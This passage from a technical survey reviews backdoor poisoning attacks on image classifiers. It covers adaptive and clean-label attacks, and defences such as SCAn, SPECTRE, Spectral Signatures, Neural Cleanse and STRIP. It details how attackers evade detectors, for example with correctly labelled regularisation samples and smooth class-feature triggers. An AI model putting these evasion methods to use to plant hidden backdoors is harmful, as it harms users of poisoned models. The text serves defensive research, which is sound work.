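$$J_t = n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^{\top} S^{-1} \Delta$$

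Spectral Signatures relies on the same factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and the same gap, but it doesn't adjust for the ordinary spread. Since any class can be split in two to some extent, SCAn compares $J_t$ across classes with the same median-based index as Neural Cleanse, and flags any class whose index exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

When set to catch 95% of the classes infected by TaCT, SCAn flagged only 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes. A trusted set of 0.3% of the data was enough to detect a single backdoor. But SCAn compares classes with one another, as Neural Cleanse does, and has the same weakness. With a trusted set of 1%, it began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target.

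Tang and colleagues tried to defeat SCAn themselves. An attacker who knew $S$ could design a trigger around it, so they checked whether an attacker could estimate $S$ from a substitute network. They trained 100 networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The estimates of $S$ differed by about as much as their own size, so a substitute network would tell the attacker little. They also ran an automated search that adjusted the trigger to lower SCAn's score, retraining the network at every step. After 10,000 steps and a month of computing, the score had not fallen meaningfully. But the search changed only the trigger's appearance and kept TaCT's way of labelling the images, which Qi and colleagues later changed.

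### SPECTRE rescales the data before scoring it

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested small amounts of poison in *SPECTRE*. They altered one pixel in each of 125 truck images, labelled the images "deer" and added them to the 5,000 deer images in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 62.7% of the time. Spectral Signatures removed none of the 125 images, and after retraining the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the clean images the filter removed instead, though chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

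Varying the trigger hid larger amounts of poison. When 500 poisoned images shared a single altered pixel, Spectral Signatures removed 471 of them. When each image carried one of two possible altered pixels, it removed only 172. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 91.4% of the time when both pixels were present.

Spectral Signatures can miss a clear gap between clean and poisoned images. Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. The poisoned images, 2.5% of the class, have the same spread, but their mean is 8 units away in the second direction. The gap adds $0.025 \times 0.975 \times 8^2 = 1.56$ to the variance there, for a total of 2.56, compared with 100 in the first direction. Spectral Signatures therefore scores the images along the first direction, where clean and poisoned images look the same.

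If the defender knew the spread of the clean images in each direction, they could divide the data by it, which is called whitening. The variances would become 1 and 2.56, and the second direction would stand out. Whitening has to use the covariance of the clean images alone. The covariance of the whole class includes the poison's contribution, so whitening with it would leave a variance of 1 in both directions.

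SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance from the contaminated class, without trusted images. It assumes that clean representations follow a multidimensional bell curve. It looks for a quadratic function of the data that varies much more than it would under a bell curve, discards the images responsible, and repeats until it finds no such function. This is reliable only if the number of images grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues' representations had 4,096 dimensions, and $4{,}096^2$ is about 17 million, so SPECTRE first projects them onto their $k$ most variable directions, where $k$ is much smaller than 4,096.

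With $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ for the estimated clean mean and covariance, the whitened representation of image $i$ and its score are

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu), \qquad \tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the projected representation and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data. Clean data alone would give the identity matrix $I$, so $\tilde\Sigma - I$ shows the directions in which poison has added variance, and $Q$ gives those directions more weight. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the one in Spectral Signatures, which uses only the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4. They choose the $k$ and the class to filter that give the highest average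 score, then remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.

SPECTRE removed 122 of the 125 poisoned truck images and reduced the attack success rate to zero. In a similar comparison, the filter removed none without whitening and 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance. After SPECTRE and retraining, no attack in the main tests with altered pixels and faint wave patterns succeeded more than 0.4% of the time.

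Hayase and colleagues claim that SPECTRE removes the backdoor completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their appendix contains exceptions. They repeated the pixel attacks on ten other pairs of classes. With three varied pixels and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image for three of the pairs (deer and automobile, dog and cat, and frog and bird), and the attacks still succeeded 21% to 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations in an earlier layer. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies models trained on a small synthetic summary of a dataset, also found that SPECTRE performed inconsistently across datasets.

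### Making the trigger unreliable in training

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for latent separation, and each suggests a way to reduce it. If the network learns a trigger signal strong enough to override everything else in the picture, the attacker should penalise strong signals. If the network learns a separate shortcut for triggered images, the attacker should make that shortcut give wrong answers.

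An attacker who controls only the data can help hide the poison by adding triggered images with correct labels. Qi and colleagues call these regularisation samples, and use "payload samples" for triggered images labelled as the target class. A network that predicted the target class whenever the trigger appeared would misclassify the regularisation samples. The attacker also picks at random which triggered images keep their correct labels, so no simple rule separates the two kinds. To fit them all, the network has to combine the trigger with details of each image. With TaCT, the network can learn the simpler rule of predicting the target class when the trigger appears on an image from the source class.

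Regularisation samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts weaker triggers in the training images and uses the full trigger only in the attack, where it can outweigh what the network learned from the regularisation samples. The training triggers vary from image to image, which should keep the payload samples from forming a cluster.

Adap-Blend applies this to the blended-image attack. Each training image carries only parts of a faint overlay, and the attacker later uses the whole overlay. In Adap-Patch, each training image carries one of several faint patches, and the attacker later combines stronger patches.

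### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared their attacks with six others, using 150 payload samples (0.3% of the training set) for each attack and averaging three runs. They tried each filter with and without random flips and crops in training and reported the better result, which favours the defences. In the table, the first number under each filter is its elimination rate, the share of payload samples it removed, and the second is the attack success rate after retraining. All figures are percentages.

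| Attack | Success with no defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch (BadNets) | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100 / 1.1 | 99.1 / 1.0 | 100 / 0.8 |
| Blended image | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| Sample-specific trigger | 95.3 | 63.5 / 1.1 | 0 / 95.3 | 91.8 / 0.9 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Input-aware trigger | 97.5 | 87.8 / 72.4 | 30.6 / 69.7 | 62.9 / 46.3 | 99.8 / 7.7 |
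| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 93.6 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 66.7 / 32.9 | 100 / 1.6 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 33.1 / 65.2 | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 1.7 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 78.2 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 94.8 |

Spectral Signatures did only slightly better than chance against the two adaptive attacks. It removed 20 of the 150 payload samples (13.3%) in one attack and 15 (10.0%) in the other. It discards 225 images per class here, about 4.5% of the data, so random removal would remove about 4.5% of the payload.

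The elimination rate is a poor guide to whether a filter has stopped an attack. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poison for both TaCT and the sample-specific trigger, but after retraining the success rate was 96.4% for TaCT and 1.1% for the sample-specific trigger. About 56 TaCT images remained after filtering, and in a separate test 50 were enough for a success rate of 93.9%.

The ordinary blended-image attack already got past activation clustering and SCAn, so we can learn little about Adap-Blend's new features from its results against those two filters. SPECTRE provides better evidence, since it removed 96.4% of the poison in the ordinary version and 6.9% in the adaptive one. SCAn's failure on the ordinary version also depended on the amount of poison. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images, SCAn removed 94.7% of it, as one might expect from a score that grows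 with the poisoned share.

Adap-Patch uses different patches from the BadNets attack in the table, so Qi and colleagues also tested its patches without the correctly labelled regularisation samples. SCAn then removed 92.0% of the payload and SPECTRE removed 94.7%, whereas neither removed any of it in the full attack. This is good evidence that the regularisation samples, rather than the choice of patches, hide the poison from these two filters.

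### Which part of the attack matters?

Qi and colleagues removed parts of Adap-Blend and ran SPECTRE again.

| Version of Adap-Blend | Success with no defence | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation samples | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Same trigger in training and attack | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Complete | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The attack depends on both parts. SPECTRE finds most of the payload if the regularisation samples are left out, and the backdoor works only about half the time without the weaker, varied training triggers.

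SPECTRE still removed at least 90% of TaCT's payload when Qi and colleagues gave the attack Adap-Patch's varied set of patches. Evidently, it matters that the correctly labelled images come from all classes at random. By contrast, adding such images to an attack with several altered pixels, similar to the one Hayase and colleagues had used, cut SPECTRE's elimination rate from 64.0% to 10.0% and raised the attack success rate after retraining from 2.4% to 62.5%.

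### What hiding the poison costs

Adding regularisation samples makes the backdoor harder to find but less reliable. With 150 payload samples and 50 regularisation samples, Adap-Blend succeeded 86.5% of the time and SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the payload. With 200 regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed nothing and the success rate was 74.1%. With 450, the success rate fell to 56.5%, with no further gain in stealth against SPECTRE.

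The attacker also has to avoid using too many or too few payload samples. Near 1,000, both attacks become much easier to detect, because the trigger is common enough for the network to learn a strong signal despite the regularisation. With only 50, Adap-Blend succeeds 18.1% of the time, though Adap-Patch still reaches 75.1%. Using less poison doesn't hide an ordinary attack, since SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the payload from a blended-image attack with 50 poisoned images.

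Even the complete attacks leave some separation between poisoned and clean images. Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the true list of poisoned images, which no defender would have. The groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. Silhouette scores, computed with the same list, were 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the other six attacks. A better filter might be able to use the remaining separation. Attackers who control training, as in Tan and Shokri's attack, can remove more of it, and Qi and colleagues leave open whether a data-only attacker could remove all of it.

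The attacks' results are weaker on other networks and datasets. With the VGG-16 network, Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's payload and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's, while the other three filters removed none. On traffic signs, it removed 43.0% and 74.4%, respectively, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues don't report success rates after retraining for these tests, so it is unclear whether Spectral Signatures would have stopped the attacks.

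On traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the payload from either adaptive attack, but it also removed none from TaCT, the input-aware attack or the ordinary blended image. In this setup it filters only the class with the highest score, so it may have filtered the wrong class. The comparison is clearer on a ten-class set of larger photographs, where SPECTRE removed all the payload from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones.

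### Do the same attacks pass STRIP and Neural Cleanse?

Qi and colleagues designed their attacks against filters that rely on latent separation, but they also tested them on STRIP and Neural Cleanse. They set STRIP's threshold to reject 10% of clean inputs. For Neural Cleanse, they measured the attack success rate after applying its procedure for unlearning the backdoor.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Triggered inputs rejected by STRIP | Success after Neural Cleanse |
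|---|---|---|
| Corner patch (BadNets) | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Blended image | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 7.4% | 72.4% |

Adap-Patch evades Spectral Signatures, but Neural Cleanse and STRIP can each stop it. Its trigger at attack time is still a few strong patches, which Neural Cleanse can reproduce with a small mask and which survive STRIP's blending. The attacker can use weaker patches to avoid STRIP, but the attack then succeeds less often. One choice of patches lowered STRIP's rejection rate to 70.0% and the attack success rate to 86.5%, and another lowered them to 5.3% and 25.6%.

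Adap-Blend evades all three defences on CIFAR-10. Most of its success against Neural Cleanse and STRIP comes from its large, faint trigger, since the ordinary blended image already passed Neural Cleanse and nearly passed STRIP. Its adaptive features matter mainly against Spectral Signatures and related filters. Neural attention distillation, a repair method that retrains the model under the guidance of a copy fine-tuned on clean images, reduced Adap-Blend's success rate to 9.5%, but clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 81.2%.

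### The payload still carries wrong labels

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are adaptive but not clean-label attacks. The attacker draws payload samples from all ten classes and relabels them as the target class, so a person would see that about nine in ten are mislabelled. The regularisation samples have correct labels, but they can't plant a backdoor on their own.

A defender could therefore look for images that don't match their labels instead of groups in the latent representations. Turner and colleagues' filter, for example, ranks images by their loss under a classifier trained on a small trusted set. It might find payload samples that all four latent-separation filters miss, but Qi and colleagues did not test their attacks against such a filter.

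## Do clean-label attacks get past the three defences?

Several clean-label attacks get past every one of the three defences they were tested against, but few were tested against all three. Most of them are designed only to fool a person who checks labels. When they also evade Neural Cleanse or STRIP, the cause is probably a faint trigger spread over the whole image, which can evade those two defences even when the poisoned images are mislabelled. Correct labels seem to matter more against Spectral Signatures, because they make the poisoned images resemble the rest of their class, but Spectral Signatures still removed most of the poison in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.

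### Why a model ignores a correctly labelled trigger

If a network already recognises a bird, training it on a stamped image of that bird does little to teach it the stamp. Suppose the network gives the labelled class, "bird", a probability $p$ of 0.98. The usual loss, $-\ln p$, is then only 0.02. A stamped truck labelled "bird" might start with a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 6.9. The gradient that raises the labelled class's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.02 for the bird and 0.999 for the truck. The mislabelled truck therefore provides a training signal about 50 times as strong for learning the stamp.

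One answer is to use far more poison. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a faint brightness pattern to some images of the target class and change nothing else. Later papers call this attack SIG. The attacker knows nothing about the network. On handwritten digits, the attack had the following success rates with the pattern at the same strength as in training:

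| Share of the target class poisoned | Target "2" | Target "4" | Target "7" | Target "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 23% | 28% | 67% |
| 30% | 71% | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| 40% | 85% | 69% | 70% | 91% |

These shares are 2% to 4% of the whole training set. Success falls rapidly when the attacker poisons less than 20% of the class. Using a stronger pattern at attack time raises success in the last row to between 90% and 99%. The brute-force approach needs a larger share on more varied pictures. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that simply stamping correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images works only when the attacker poisons an extreme share of the class, such as 70%.

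Poisoning too many images undermines the attack. Barni and colleagues point out that the trigger should be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every ordinary image of that class. A user who checked each class's accuracy would notice this at once.

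### Harder images

Turner and colleagues tried two ways of making the poisoned images in their label-consistent attack harder to recognise by their content. One used a generative model to move each image slightly towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, small changes that push a separately trained classifier towards a wrong answer.

To test whether the network relied on the trigger, they tracked its loss on the poisoned images throughout training. With the trigger present, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout. The network had learned to recognise these images by their trigger and could not classify them without it.

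Adversarial perturbations worked better than the generative method, and Turner and colleagues suggest an explanation that is relevant to detection. Images that the generative model moves towards another class tend to be blurry. The network can classify them with only a weak link between trigger and class, because they contain little else to go on, but that link fails on a sharp photograph of, say, a truck. An adversarial image contains signs of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger in spite of them. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images made the attack stronger, while adding enough to wipe out their content made it weaker.

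An attacker can also leave the images unchanged apart from the trigger and choose carefully which ones to poison. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) place the trigger on images that are already unusual for their class. The attacker supplies the data for one class and sees neither the other classes nor the victim's network. To find the unusual images, the attacker uses a pretrained network, such as one trained on a large public collection of photographs.

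They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with three existing triggers, poisoning 10% of the target class, which is 1% of the training set. Choosing unusual images instead of random ones raised the success rate of the SIG pattern from 60.5% to 80.6%, that of a faint overlaid picture from 37.6% to 52.9%, and that of a small patch from 45.0% to 91.7%. The gains were smaller on traffic signs, which look little like the photographs the network was pretrained on. There, the patch's success rate rose only from 5.8% to 10.9%.

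Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, propose a measure of how much an image's content still gives away once the trigger is on it:

$$\mathcal{M} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^c}\big[f_c(x + P(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^c$ is the distribution of images from the target class $c$, $P(x)$ is the change the trigger makes to image $x$, and $f_c$ is the probability that a clean model gives to class $c$. A low value means a clean model has trouble recognising the poisoned images, so a model trained on them relies more on the trigger. The measure is one of several terms in an earlier mathematical bound on how often a backdoor fails.

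Xiang and colleagues study training sets that a user has enlarged with artificial images from a generative model. Existing clean-label attacks work poorly on such images. On one dataset, $\mathcal{M}$ was 0.33 when an existing attack poisoned natural photographs and 0.45 when it poisoned generated ones. Xiang and colleagues instead place the trigger in the generative model's internal representation of the image, which lowered $\mathcal{M}$ to 0.38. They report that this improves attack success by 46.43% on average. A higher $\mathcal{M}$ is a less convincing explanation for the weak attacks on their second dataset, photographs of pets, where $\mathcal{M}$ was 0.29 for natural images and 0.30 for generated ones, a difference too small to account for much.

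### Images that teach the same lesson as a mislabelled one

Two attacks leave the trigger out of the training images. The hidden-trigger attack slightly alters a picture of the target class until a network's latent representation of it is close to that of a triggered picture from another class. For example, an altered picture of a bird still looks like a bird to a person, but its latent representation is close to that of a truck with the trigger stamped on it. Training the network to label the altered picture as a bird therefore makes it classify the stamped truck as a bird too.

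The Sleeper Agent attack, published in 2022, matches gradients instead of representations. A training example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the network's weights. The attacker looks for small changes to correctly labelled bird pictures that make them push the weights in the same direction as a stamped truck labelled "bird" would. If the directions match, the network learns the same rule from the bird pictures as it would from the mislabelled truck.

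According to Zeng and colleagues, both attacks redirect images from only one source class and need data from every class to work well. In the original tests of the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker also knew the pretrained network that the victim started from and trained further.

### Triggers made from the class's own features

Most of the attacks so far use a trigger unrelated to the target class, so a network has to learn from scratch that a stamp means "bird". Zeng and colleagues instead use a faint pattern that already raises a network's confidence in the target class. They compute it with a substitute network, using examples of the target class and public images of other things. Since the pattern depends mostly on what the target class looks like, it still works when the victim's network differs from the substitute.

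With 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the ordinary dirty-label patch with the same number of images. On photographs of 83 public figures, three poisoned images gave a success rate of 99.9%. On a 200-class dataset, poisoning 50 of 100,000 images gave 85.8%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests.

The older clean-label attacks rarely succeeded in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack succeeded 3.2% of the time, the hidden-trigger attack 4.9% and Sleeper Agent 6.0%, with the last two measured only on their single source class. The comparison puts these attacks at a disadvantage because it used 25 poisoned images, far fewer than they were designed to use. Turner and colleagues report reliable success only from about 300 images.

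A test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that poisoning works better on images that are hard to recognise, even for Narcissus, whose trigger makes them easier to recognise. With 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded 13.1% of the time when those images were easy, 56.2% when they were chosen at random and 89.7% when they were hard. The original method chooses images at random, yet 56.2% is far below the 97.4% that Narcissus reports for the same dataset, number of images and type of network. The success of a 25-image attack evidently depends a great deal on details of training and on which images the attacker picks.

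*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to every class at once. A positive trigger is one that moves an image closer to the target class even on a clean network. The attack computes a separate faint trigger for each image and chosen target, as Marksman does, but the attacker only needs to poison the data, not control training. It has dirty-label and clean-label versions. Without poisoning, such triggers have a low success rate on a network the attacker has never seen, and the poisoned data strengthen the network's existing weakness to them.

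### Neural Cleanse and a trigger that looks natural

Neural Cleanse examines only the finished model, not the training labels. A corner patch that works on all images should create the same detectable shortcut in the model whether the attacker added it to training images of trucks or birds. Neural Cleanse would therefore probably catch the patch that Nguyen and colleagues placed on unusual images, but they report Neural Cleanse results only for the SIG pattern.

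The anomaly index stayed below 2 on CIFAR-10 with that pattern on 10% of the target class. The pattern covers the whole image, so it violates the assumption that the trigger is small. The index also stayed below 2 for Peng and colleagues' dirty-label version of a wave pattern, which suggests that the trigger's shape matters more here than the labels.

The Narcissus trigger has the same advantage. At attack time it changes each pixel by up to 48 of 255 brightness levels. Neural Cleanse represents a trigger with a mask, and moving a mid-grey pixel by 48 levels towards black or white takes a mask value of at least $48/127.5 \approx 0.38$. Summed over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, that gives a trigger size of about 385. In the earlier traffic-sign example, the defence would have missed any recovered trigger larger than about 38. The search might find a smaller pattern that also works,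 so 385 is only a rough upper guide, but it is about ten times that threshold.

A trigger built from class features also undermines Neural Cleanse's comparison between classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) ran the search on a class without a backdoor and obtained a trigger that worked almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" resembled an airplane. Networks without backdoors are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network misclassify most images. Neural Cleanse's search minimises the same loss as the methods that find these patterns. If clean classes have such patterns, a backdoor that uses one is harder to distinguish from an ordinary weakness. Zeng and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not robustly mitigate their attack. They think the attack resists defences in general because its trigger is as persistent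 as the class's real features, so attempts to remove it damage accuracy first.

Neural Cleanse would probably miss the hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent for a different reason. Their triggers are source-specific, like those of Li and colleagues, which it also missed. The nearest test is in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023), which matches gradients, as Sleeper Agent does, and reports anomaly indices below 2. Semi-supervised training uses many unlabelled images, so this result only suggests that Neural Cleanse would miss Sleeper Agent.

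### STRIP and a trigger that never had to win

STRIP depends on the trigger determining the prediction regardless of what else is in the image. Dirty-label attacks tend to produce such a trigger, because the network is trained to classify a stamped truck as "bird" despite the truck. In a clean-label attack, the stamped training images really are birds, so the network never trains on images where the stamp and the content conflict, and it may learn to treat the trigger as one piece of evidence among several. When STRIP blends in another photograph, it adds contrary evidence, and the prediction may become uncertain, as it does for a clean image.

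This reasoning applies less well to some clean-label attacks than to others. Turner and colleagues' adversarial images contain features of a wrong class, which brings the conflict back. STRIP should therefore do better against their attack, especially when the attacker uses a visible corner patch at attack time, but they did not test this.

Nguyen and colleagues tested STRIP, again on the SIG pattern. The entropies for triggered and clean images were similar, so a threshold would separate them poorly. The paper shows only the entropy distributions, not detection rates. The result is also weak evidence that correct labels help an attack evade STRIP, since STRIP missed every image with a dirty-label wave trigger when Peng and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.

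Huang and colleagues report that the clean-label version of their attack passes both STRIP and Spectral Signatures. They also report that both defences easily catch an earlier clean-label attack on video classifiers, even though it keeps the labels correct and computes its trigger from the target class's features, much as Narcissus does. The trigger in that attack is a strong, visible patch that stays the same for all videos.

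### Spectral Signatures and poison that belongs in its class

The poisoned images that Spectral Signatures is meant to find are mostly trucks, frogs and ships labelled as birds in a dirty-label attack, but real birds in a clean-label attack. Clean-label poisoned images therefore share most of their features with the clean images, and the distance $\Delta$ between the averages of the two groups should shrink to what the trigger alone contributes.

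Nguyen and colleagues measured how much poison the filter removes when the attacker poisons 10% of a CIFAR-10 class but keeps the labels correct. "Unusual" images are those chosen with a pretrained network.

| Trigger | Images poisoned | Poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Random | 32.8% | 50.1% |
| Patch | Unusual | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Faint picture | Random | 75.6% | 49.9% |
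| Faint picture | Unusual | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| SIG pattern | Random | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| SIG pattern | Unusual | 50.8% | 50.0% |

The filter discarded half of the clean data in every test, so random deletion would also remove about 50% of the poisoned images. The filter did clearly better than that only against the faint picture on random images. It did worse than chance against the patch on random images, so it must have scored the poisoned images as more typical of their class than the clean ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, it removed nearly all the images with a dirty-label patch while discarding far less clean data.

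A weak backdoor leaves a weak signal, but this can't fully explain the filter's poor performance. The randomly placed patch worked only 45.0% of the time, while the same patch on unusual images worked 91.7% of the time, and the filter was still close to chance. Nguyen and colleagues don't report attack success after retraining, but the backdoor would probably survive, because removing half of the poison along with half of the clean images leaves the poisoned share of the data unchanged.

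The label-consistent attack did much worse against the same defence, which removed 94.4% of its poisoned images in Qi and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that the attack alters these images so that the network can't recognise them without the trigger. The network then has to rely mostly on the trigger to predict the label, and a strong trigger signal separates poisoned images from clean ones. Altering an image to make the attack work better can therefore make the image easier to detect. The poisoned images that remained still gave the attack a 40.8% success rate after retraining.

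The hidden-trigger attack, which Spectral Signatures mostly missed, avoids this problem because its training images contain no trigger.

Narcissus has yet another advantage, which is that it needs so few images. Twenty-five poisoned birds among 5,000 are 0.5% of the class. The lemma behind Spectral Signatures guarantees detection at that share only if the two groups are $\sqrt{6/0.005} \approx 35$ standard deviations apart. Tran and colleagues' measurements on ordinary backdoors implied a gap of about 4. At that distance, and with $\sigma^2$ for the ordinary variance, the poison adds

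$$0.005 \times 0.995 \times 4^2\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.08\,\sigma^2$$

to the variance along the line between the groups, compared with about $1.3\,\sigma^2$ when 500 images in a class of 5,500 carry the trigger. An increase of 8% is unlikely to turn the top singular vector towards the poison. The filter could still catch some of the images by luck, but the calculation gives little reason to expect more.

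### The results side by side

A dash in the table marks missing evidence. The label-consistent figures come from Qi and colleagues, and the SIG figures from Nguyen and colleagues. The hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent figures come from Zeng and colleagues, except for the Spectral Signatures result, which comes from the hidden-trigger paper and was measured with a larger share of poisoned data. All success rates are for CIFAR-10.

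| Attack | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Spectral Signatures | Designed against a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, Turner and colleagues | 0.3% | 93.6% | – | – | Removes 94.4% of poison | No, only against human inspection |
| SIG, Barni and colleagues | 1% | 60.5% | – | – | Close to chance | No, only against human inspection |
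| SIG on unusual images, Nguyen and colleagues | 1% | 80.6% | Index below 2 | Similar entropies | Close to chance | No |
| Hidden trigger | 0.05% | 4.9%, one source class | – | – | Flags nothing in most tests | No |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.05% | 6.0%, one source class | – | – | – | No |
| Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues | 0.05% | 97.4%, or 56.2% when repeated | Not robustly mitigated | – | – | One version, against a frequency filter |
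| Positive triggers, Huang and colleagues | – | – | – | Reported to pass | Reported to pass | Partly: avoids the fixed patch that STRIP and Spectral Signatures catch |
| Fixed patch on video | – | – | – | Caught | Caught | – |
| *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* | – | – | – | Entropies overlap | – | – |
| Generated images, Xiang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – |

More than half of the cells for the three defences are empty. Xiang and colleagues claim robustness against state-of-the-art defences, but that claim is too general to show which of the three the attack would get past.

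The clearest case of adaptation was against a defence outside the three, a simple filter that detects fine, high-frequency detail. The original Narcissus trigger contains a lot of this detail, and the filter identified it effectively. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to smooth, low-frequency patterns, and the filter no longer worked well. The change was easy because the attacker computes the trigger by optimisation and can add a constraint to the search. None of the attacks in the table adds such a constraint to lower a score from Neural Cleanse, STRIP or Spectral Signatures, so deliberate evasion explains little of the success of clean-label attacks against these defences.

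### An independent comparison

Inventors of attacks choose the datasets and settings for their own tests, so an independent test is useful. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks, of which only Narcissus was clean-label. The experiments used four network architectures and images from three sources: handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and ImageNet-1K (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

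Narcissus turned out to depend heavily on the dataset. Without any defence, it had these average success rates:

| Network | Digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.08% | 82.4% | 0.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07% | 84.0% | 0.72% |
| VGG-19 | 0.13% | 61.3% | 1.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17% | 47.2% | 0.22% |

The attack had almost no effect on digits and ImageNet-1K. A shortage of poison doesn't explain the CIFAR-100 result, because even the lowest rate Abad and colleagues tested, 0.5% of the data, equals half a class. Zeng and colleagues had used a tenth of that rate. Their claim that the attack is highly effective across datasets holds for the three they chose, but Abad and colleagues show that it doesn't hold in general.

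Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tested whether three model detectors, Neural Cleanse and two newer methods, could identify them. The detectors found the successful dirty-label patch attacks across different architectures but missed the successful Narcissus attacks. Narcissus failed on digits, so classifying those models as clean was not a real mistake, and the evidence for evasion comes from CIFAR-100. This evidence agrees with what the inventors of Narcissus reported for Neural Cleanse, and it comes from researchers with no stake in the attack.

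The results for Spectral Signatures look worse at first sight than they are. On CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures, they were:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success after the defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

A class in CIFAR-100 has only 500 images, 1% of the training set. If a dirty-label attack relabels 0.5% of the data as one target class, about a third of that class is poison. The share rises to half at 1%, about 84% at 5%, and about 96% at 20%. Spectral Signatures assumes that the poison is a minority. When it is a large majority, the class average lies close to the poisoned images, and the filter gives its highest scores to the clean ones. The results at the upper end of the table mainly reflect this broken assumption.

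The figures are even less informative about clean-label attacks. Narcissus poisons only images in the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% exclude it. Part of the rise may also come from the attacks themselves, several of which work poorly at low poisoning rates. The first row shows a more straightforward problem for the defence, because even with no poison, clean accuracy averaged 69.1% with the filter, compared with about 80% for the same four architectures without it. Discarding a fixed number of images lowers accuracy more when each class has only 500.

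Every defence ran with the default settings in its public code. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair choice, since a defender facing an unknown attack cannot tune the settings. They concede that it probably understates what several defences can do. For Spectral Signatures, the main setting is the number of images to remove, and a default chosen for ten large classes may work poorly for a hundred small ones. Chance also affects the results, as the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences across ten runs of the patch attack on CIFAR-100.

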